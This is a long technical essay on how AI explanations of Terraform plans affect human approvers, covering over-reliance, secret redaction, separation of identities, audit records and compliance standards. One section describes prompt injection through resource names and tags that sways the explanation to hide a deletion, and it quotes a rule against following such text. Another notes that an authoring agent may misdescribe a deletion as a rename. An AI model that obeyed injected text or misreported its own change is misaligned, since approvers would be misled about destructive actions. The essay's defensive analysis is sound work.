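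Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to help analyze 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. They argue that a team's expertise and the way it organizes review determine whether AI helps or harms. In the GitHub projects they also examined, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for people's pull requests. This seems to contradict a study they cite by Yu and colleagues, in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if people now review more of the agents' pull requests but review each one less thoroughly.

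Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Respondents were willing to review them if the author gave a reason for the change, evidence that it worked, and a person who would take responsibility for it. When these were missing, the reviewer had to supply them. A model's explanation can hide what is missing. For example, the smooth explanation of the orders plan invented a reason for the firewall change, and an approver who believed it would see no need to question the author.

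### Losing the skill to check

An approver who reads explanations every day gets less practice at reading plans. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named loss of skill as a problem with AI tools, and 73.7% named over-dependence. These answers are about AI-assisted development in general and don't show that anyone's skill declined. Kamalı and colleagues cite a warning that people may adopt AI faster than they develop the skills to review and debug its work.

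Explanations could also teach newcomers, who may recognize `skip_final_snapshot` next time after reading what it does. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI-assisted knowledge work in which people given fluent help felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Junior engineers may also learn less from their colleagues. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% said that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase.

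Loss of skill would also distort a team's measurements. In the break-even example, suppose that after two years of using explanations, the reviewer alone catches 45% of faults instead of 60%. The explanation then helps whenever the model flags more than 23% of faults, instead of 46%. A team that compared reviews with and without explanations at that point would find the explanations more useful than before, partly because its reviewers had got worse.

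Approvers sometimes still have to read a plan without an explanation, for example when the Plan Analyzer's filter blocks the input. Having each approver practice reading some plans unaided would maintain that skill and show whether it is declining.

### Judging the plan before reading the explanation

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves first and then use the AI's review as an extra check. For a Terraform plan, the approver could write down every deletion, replacement and change to network access or permissions, and only then open the explanation. In the earlier example, the reviewer would catch 60% of faults alone and then 95% of any remaining ones that the model flagged:

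> 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95*r*

If the approver does the first review properly, this can't fall below 60%. Even for faults that the model flags only 20% of the time, it gives 68% instead of 43%. But if approvers hurry through the first review because they know an explanation is coming, and catch only 40%, the final figure for those faults is 51%, which is worse than having no explanation.

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation has some of the best evidence of any remedy for over-reliance, though that evidence doesn't come from infrastructure. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which it reduced over-reliance. People may dislike it, however. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which participants found the most effective measures of this kind frustrating. *Rethinking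 Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to see the AI's review at the start rather than ask for it when they wanted it. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This result doesn't show whether seeing the review first helped them catch more problems.

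Asking people questions about the AI's output is a less demanding alternative. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before writing, the AI listed the steps it would take. One group had to identify the assumptions behind those steps, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a team that chose the more popular question might choose the one that reduces over-reliance less.

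Someone approving the orders plan could ask what would have to be true for "the overall risk is low" to be correct. The database would have to keep its data after the rename, and the plan shows that it won't. A writing task is very different from changing a production database, though, and the question may become a formality after approvers have asked it many times.

### Links to the plan and lists of what is missing

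An explanation that links each claim to a line in the plan makes false claims easier to catch. The experiment by Gao and colleagues weakly supports this. All the participants who wrote that they doubted or disagreed with the AI's reasoning had seen explanations attached to lines of code, and one noticed that the reasoning contradicted the recommendation. But the AI's recommendations were correct, so this skepticism sometimes led people to the wrong answer. Links might even make reviewers more likely to miss problems that the explanation leaves out, since Tufano and colleagues found that people concentrate on the places a review points to.

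A tool could counter this by listing what the explanation left out. None of these studies tested such a list, but it would aim to raise the share of unflagged faults that the reviewer catches, which is 30% in the calculation. For faults that the model flags 20% of the time, that share would have to rise to about 51% just to offset the explanation's harm.

The model shouldn't write the list itself, because it may not know what it overlooked. A short script can compare the plan JSON with the text of the explanation:

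```
jq -r '.resource_changes[]
  | select(.change.actions != ["no-op"])
  | "\(.change.actions | join("+")) \(.address)"' plan.json |
while read -r action address; do
  grep -qF "$address" explanation.txt || echo "$action $address"
done | sort
```

It prints the action and address of every changed resource that the explanation doesn't name. For the useful explanation of the orders plan, it would print only the 40 tag updates. For the smooth one, it would print all 43 entries, starting with these:

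```
create module.orders_db.aws_db_instance.main
delete module.db.aws_db_instance.main
```

Sorting by action happens to put the two parts of the accident next to each other. The script can't check whether the explanation is right about the resources it names, and it can't list what is missing from the plan itself, such as the finance team's reporting job. A standard warning about these gaps at the end of every explanation would be accurate, but approvers would probably stop reading it within a week.

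### Planted faults for approvers

To find out whether its approvers still check plans, a team can occasionally give them one with a planted fault. The pipeline must block that plan whatever the approver decides, and someone must tell the approver the result soon afterwards. Knowing that some plans contain planted faults may also keep people alert, though none of the studies above tested this.

Real faults are too rare for a team to measure how well its approvers catch them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about automated graders in which an ordinary sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting faults helps, but a single team can't plant many without wasting its approvers' time. If it plants one a month, an approver who catches nine of the twelve in a year might have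 a true catch rate anywhere from about 47% to 91%. Twelve faults are enough to discover that someone approves everything, but not to tell whether explanations help.

### The missing experiment

To settle how explanations change what reviewers catch, an experiment would need to ask people who approve Terraform plans at work to approve or reject realistic ones, some with an explanation and some without. Some of the explanations would have to be wrong. Gao and colleagues propose a similar design for code review, combining three levels of explanation with correct and flawed recommendations.

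A Terraform study would need two explanations of each dangerous plan, one that reports the fault and one that omits it. Real model outputs would be better than edited ones, because deleting a sentence may leave an obvious gap. Some safe plans should come with false warnings, to measure errors of commission. Many other safe plans should have accurate explanations, or participants will learn to expect a fault every time. Each approver would see a given plan only once, randomly assigned to come with one of its explanations or none. Another group would record their own judgments before seeing the explanation.

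The researchers would count how many dangerous plans people stopped, how many safe ones they held up, and how long they took, separately for each kind of fault. Measuring catch rates separately for flagged and unflagged faults also reduces the number of decisions needed. If the true rates on unflagged faults were 60% without an explanation and 30% with one, about 40 decisions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 60% to 43% in a mixture of flagged and unflagged faults would take about 130 in each condition. Both numbers rise if each person decides on several plans, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A separate test without approvers can measure the share of faults that a model flags.

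A test held in a single afternoon wouldn't show what happens after months of mostly correct explanations, when people may have stopped checking. The researchers could retest the same approvers after six months of normal work, and include a session without explanations to see whether anyone had become worse at reading a plan.

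## Security and audit demands on an approval

To explain a plan, a model needs the plan file, which often contains passwords. After the change, an auditor may ask who approved it and what they relied on. An explanation can therefore create security and audit problems even if it helps the approver catch more faults.

### Passwords in the plan file

HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* confirms that Terraform hides sensitive values on screen but stores them in its state and plan files, where anyone with access can read them. HashiCorp's *terraform show command* warns that the command's `-json` option, which is used to produce plan JSON, displays sensitive values in plain text.

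Along with the changes, the command writes the configuration and the current state to the plan JSON, so the file for a plan that only corrects a tag can contain the password of a database that the plan doesn't touch. The trimming script shown earlier drops the configuration and the state, but for the online shop's orders plan it would still pass on the old database's password, which is in `before`.

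Redaction can miss secrets. IBM, which owns HashiCorp, publishes a function that replaces values flagged as sensitive in the resource changes, variables, outputs, planned values and earlier state. The function skips the list of drift and the copy of the configuration. If somebody had changed the orders database's backup schedule by hand, the drift entry would hold the whole database record, including the password. A password that an author typed straight into the file appears in the configuration copy as a constant.

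A filter for passwords that nobody flagged has to match the format of the text it scans. A freeCodeCamp programming tutorial shows how to build a pull request reviewer that blanks out text such as `password = "..."` before sending the code to Claude. The same pattern would miss the secret in plan JSON, where a quotation mark comes between the word and the colon.

A safer script lists the settings that the model may see and drops the rest:

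```
jq '["cidr_ipv4", "from_port", "to_port",
     "deletion_protection", "skip_final_snapshot"] as $safe
  | def keep: (. // {})
      | with_entries(select(.key | IN($safe[])));
  [.resource_changes[]
   | select(.change.actions != ["no-op"])
   | {address, actions: .change.actions,
      before: (.change.before | keep),
      after:  (.change.after  | keep)}]' plan.json
```

For the orders plan, this keeps what the model needs to report both dangers and leaves out the password. But the model can't report a dangerous setting that nobody put on the list.

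Keeping secrets out of the file is better still. Since version 1.11, Terraform has supported write-only arguments, which it passes to the cloud provider without storing them in the plan or the state. For an AWS database, the configuration uses `password_wo` instead of `password`. This works only where the provider offers such an argument. A provider might also print a secret in an error message, a risk that a user raises in *Sanitize the plan output before allowing it to be viewable*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum.

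If the model runs on the reviewer's computer, the plan stays there, but an outside service means sending the plan to another company, so the team has to consider that company's rules on storing data. In either case, the team needs to redact the plan, because the model can repeat a password in its explanation, and the tool may post that explanation where everyone who can read the pull request will see it.

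Fetching a Terraform plan can require more access than a tool that only explains plans should have. According to HashiCorp's *Plans API reference*, HCP Terraform provides plan JSON only to tokens with admin-level access to the workspace. In *How to get redacted JSON plan*, a developer describes a customer who didn't want to hand over an admin-level token, and whose more limited token could fetch only a redacted version. A team can avoid the problem if the pipeline that creates the plan also redacts it and sends it to the explaining tool, which then needs no HCP Terraform token.

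### Text that sways the explanation

Whoever writes a change chooses its names, tags and descriptions, and the model reads them with the rest of the plan. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text in its input as if it were an instruction from its user. The explanation might then play down a deletion or leave it out. The person who submitted the change may not know about the injected text, since an AI agent can copy text from an outside source, and a plan can show tags that other people put on existing objects.

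The freeCodeCamp tutorial treats both the change and the model's answer as untrusted. Its prompt tells Claude never to follow instructions found in the change, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them. The program also requires a fixed answer structure and reports a failure if the answer doesn't fit. This catches garbled answers, but a model influenced by instructions in the change can still return a correctly structured "pass" with no findings.

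The tutorial's program reviews ordinary code, and a team that adapted it for Terraform plans would have to change two things. First, the program sends only the first 4,000 characters to the model. In the orders plan, the tag corrections would fill that space before the firewall rule and the new database appeared. A tool that has to cut a plan should report the cut and never call the plan safe. Second, the workflow appears to run the reviewer's code from the pull request itself, so someone who can open a pull request in that repository could alter the reviewer along with the infrastructure. Running the reviewer from the main branch prevents this.

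The most dependable defense is to limit what a swayed model can affect. As with the messages from fixed rules, ordinary code can produce the counts and the list of destructive actions and show them above the model's text. HCP Terraform already supplies the number of additions, changes, destructions, imports and actions for each plan, and the one-line scan for "delete" supplies the addresses. Whatever the model writes about the orders plan, the approver will see that Terraform plans to destroy `module.db.aws_db_instance.main`. The author chose that name too, but can't remove the entry from the list by choosing a different one.

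Like Blanco's reviewer, the model needs no credentials. *Using Claude Code With Terraform* (Stadil, 2026) describes a helper agent that can read and search files but has no tool for changing anything, so a poisoned log could only distort its summary. The program that posts the summary also needs limited permissions, because on GitHub, permission to write to pull requests can include approving them if the repository's settings let automated jobs do so.

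### A second explanation

An agent that wrote a change explains it based on what it meant to do. The agent behind the orders pull request thought it was tidying names, so it would probably describe the deletion as a rename, and might well do so again if asked a second time. A separate run that sees the plan but not the agent's conversation is more likely to report what Terraform will do. However, like Anthropic's separate AI reviewers, it may share the agent's gaps in knowledge.

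The author's explanation is still useful as a statement of intent. If the author writes "renames only" and the second explanation lists a deleted database, the approver knows to check the deletion. A tool that merged the two explanations into one summary would hide the contradiction.

The instructions for Stadil's helper agent suit this job because they have it return only the affected addresses, every deletion or replacement, and the first error. But it reports to the main agent, which may have written the change and could shorten or reword the summary. For an approval, the second explanation should go directly to the approver.

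### Separate identities

If an agent and an approver share a login, the agent can complete a change alone, and the log will show a person's approval. Each role therefore needs its own identity:

| Role | What it needs | What it must not be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author, person or agent | Edit a branch and start a speculative plan | Approve or apply the change, or alter the checks |
| Explainer | Read the redacted plan and return text | Use cloud or Terraform credentials |
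| Approver | Read the full plan and approve it | Approve a change that they wrote |
| Pipeline | Apply the saved plan that the approver accepted | Apply any other plan |

HashiCorp recommends giving an agent its own token, limited to its project, instead of a person's standing access. An agent can easily end up using a person's access by accident. Stadil warns that Claude Code's sandbox restricts what commands can change but by default still lets them read the files where developers keep AWS and SSH credentials.

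Telling an agent not to run `terraform apply` is a weak barrier. Claude Code lets a team block particular commands, but Stadil cites Anthropic's documentation that rules restricting a command's arguments are fragile. By default, as of July 2026, Claude Code's auto mode also blocks `terraform destroy` and plans that destroy resources. Stadil would rely on credentials instead, because an identity that can plan but not apply gets an error whichever command it uses to apply. Stadil runs Scalr, which sells a platform with this separation, but HashiCorp also lets HCP Terraform users set different AWS roles for planning and applying.

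### One approval for one plan

An approval on GitHub covers a set of edited files, not a plan. To tie it to one saved plan, the pipeline can compute the plan file's fingerprint, a code that changes if anything in the file changes, and record it with the approver's decision. Before applying, it checks that the file still matches:

```
echo "$APPROVED_HASH  tfplan" | sha256sum --check &&
  terraform apply tfplan
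```

If another merge leads to a new plan, the fingerprint no longer matches and Terraform applies nothing until the approver has seen the new plan. The explanation should carry the same fingerprint, so that nobody reads an old explanation next to a new plan. The author must not be able to edit the stored fingerprint. The drawback is that even an unchanged plan will usually get a new fingerprint when Terraform regenerates it, so somebody has to approve it again.

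### What the standards ask for

Many teams need an approval for auditors as well as for safety. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalog of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Its control on change, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organization to review each proposed change, approve or reject it after explicitly considering its security and privacy impact, and keep a record. The organization first decides which types of change the control covers, so it could leave out tag corrections.

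The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CM-4* explains that a related control requires the impact analysis to come before the change, while someone can still stop it. A model's explanation could be a draft of that analysis. Under the guidance in the catalog's previous edition, quoted in *Organizational Control*, the people who do the analysis should have the technical skill for it, so an approver who couldn't have found the problems without the model would be poorly suited to do it.

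NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires an organization to identify which duties different people must hold and to set access rights to match. It doesn't mention change approval. The clearest requirement for human involvement is an optional addition called dual authorization, described in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. Both must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it.

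PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, would apply to an online shop that takes cards. Under requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0.1, each production change needs a reason, a record of its security impact, tests, a way to recover from failure and documented approval by "authorized parties". Requirement 1.2.2 applies the same process to firewall changes, like the one in the orders plan. If a company reviews its own software by hand, the reviewers must be people other than the author.

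SOC 2 is a type of audit report that software companies show to customers. Its criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorize, document, test and approve changes, but the company designs its own procedure and the auditor tests whether it works as described. If the procedure requires a colleague to approve every change, letting a model approve one instead violates it. If the procedure lets a program approve certain changes, the auditor has to judge whether that program is an adequate control.

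The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, is stricter about scope. It requires firms to make sure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified". Article 17 of its technical standard adds that the functions that approve changes must be independent of those that request and implement them (both texts are on EUR-Lex). According to a recital in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), this independence is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and keep the evaluation objective. The recital also notes that changes carry risk whatever their size, so a firm can't simply exempt small ones.

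The standard requires separation between "functions", not between people. Approval by a rule that the platform team owns might therefore count as independent when an application team makes the change, though the text doesn't settle this. Approval by an agent that the application team runs itself would be much harder to defend. The standard also requires a unique identity for each staff member and calls for firms to limit shared accounts, so an agent can't use a developer's login.

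| Requirement | What an approval needs | Does it require a person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST change control | A review, a decision and a record | It doesn't say so |
| NIST dual authorization, optional | Two people who can judge the change | Yes, two |
| PCI DSS, 6.5.1 | Documented approval by authorized parties | It doesn't say so |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Approval under the company's own procedure | Only if that procedure does |
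| EU Act and technical standard | Approval by an independent function | It doesn't say so |

None of these requirements mentions AI explanations. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), which gives a supervisor's view from Malta's financial regulator, mentions AI only as a new technology whose risks firms should assess. But most of the texts were written assuming that people approve changes, and an auditor may read them that way.

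Software can supply part of the evidence for an audit. In October 2026, HashiCorp released ready-made policies for PCI DSS and NIST SP 800-53, which check whether AWS infrastructure has the settings those standards call for. Passing them shows that a firewall, for example, is set correctly, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the change to it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. An explanation of a Terraform plan gives an approver such information, but the article applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

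A tool that explains Terraform plans would almost certainly not be classed as high-risk. The nearest high-risk category is critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft guidelines from the European Commission, lists three conditions for that category. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or a supply such as water or electricity, and the organization using it must be a designated "critical entity". A safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly against physical harm, and the draft excludes tools that only inform people or serve only cybersecurity. The Commission's examples count an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as high-risk, but not one that manages trouble tickets.

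The answer could differ for an AI reviewer that can release or block changes to an electricity grid's controls, because the draft guidelines include systems that supervise another system with a safety function. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the EU amended the Act, so the final guidelines may differ from it.

The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

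As a recital on EUR-Lex explains, the amended Act requires organizations that use AI to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. This duty applies whether or not the tool is high-risk, and training approvers to recognize automation bias would be a sensible way to meet it.

### Whether outside approval prevents failures

Auditors want approvals because they expect them to prevent harm. The best-known research on this comes from DevOps Research and Assessment, a survey program now at Google Cloud that shares the abbreviation DORA with the EU's financial law. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported that approval by a manager or board outside the team was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. The program's 2019 report found that organizations with such formal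 approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no sign of fewer failures.

These findings are correlations in what people reported about their own organizations. A company with fragile systems may add an approval board because its changes keep failing, which would hide any benefit of the board. The findings also are not evidence against review by a colleague, which the researchers recommend in place of outside approval.

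The security team that approves plans at Anthropic is roughly an outside approver in this sense. If the findings carry over, explanations speed up a step that may do little to prevent outages. But a security team mostly looks for problems other than outages, such as the open firewall rule in the orders plan. That rule wouldn't interrupt any service, so it would count as a successful change in a survey of outages and rollbacks.

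The program's more recent work is about AI rather than approval boards. Its 2025 report found that greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable delivery. That makes some check on changes more valuable, but it doesn't show who should do the checking.

### Who answers for a wrong explanation

The company is accountable to its customers and regulators for an approved change, regardless of how the model explained it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) holds a financial firm's management ultimately responsible for its technology risk. The technical standard quoted in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* lets firms outsource compliance checks but leaves them fully responsible for those checks. The quoted passage doesn't cover change approvals, but it would be strange if a firm could shift more responsibility to a model than to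 a contractor.

The approver answers for the decision inside the company, but how much blame they deserve depends on what they could have known. An approver who relied on the smooth explanation could have caught the database deletion, because the orders plan lists it. It would be unfair to blame them for missing the finance team's reporting job, which isn't in the plan, unless someone had told them about it.

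Whoever introduced the tool also shares responsibility for the approval. If managers introduce explanations so that each approver can handle twice as many plans, they have decided that approvers will read less of each one. An approver with two minutes per plan can't check 43 entries, so their name on the approval makes the record look better but doesn't make the change safer.

### What the record should keep

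To work out later whether the approver, the model or the input was at fault, the company needs to know what the approver saw. Running the model again won't show this, because it may write something different, and the provider may have retired that version. The record therefore has to contain the explanation itself. For the orders plan, it might look like this:

```
change:       pull request 418, commit 9f3c2e1
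plan:         fingerprint 5b1d07...
from code:    1 to add, 41 to change, 1 to destroy
              delete module.db.aws_db_instance.main
explanation:  full text, as shown to the approver
model:        exact version, with version 12 of the prompt
model input:  the redacted plan and the team's policy file
decision:     rejected by r.lind, 2026-12-03 14:20 UTC
reason:       deletes the orders database; add a "moved" block
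```

The prompt and the input matter as much as the model version. If the redaction script removed the firewall rule's address range, the model couldn't have reported it, and the team should fix the script instead of changing models. The approver's reason is the only entry that shows they gave the approval any thought, and one sentence is enough.

HashiCorp's description of HCP Terraform's run history lists plan output, policy results, approvals and apply records, but not a model's explanation. An explanation posted as a pull request comment is in a different system, where someone may be able to edit or delete it. The pipeline should save a copy with the rest of the record, where neither the author nor the approver can change it.

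Auditors may want these records for years, and the passwords in a stored plan file would stay readable for just as long. The company can keep the redacted plan with the fingerprint of the original, and delete the original once Terraform has applied it and nobody needs it to investigate a problem. The company can't reconstruct the redacted values afterwards, but an investigation of the orders plan would need the database's address and the firewall rule's range, not the password.
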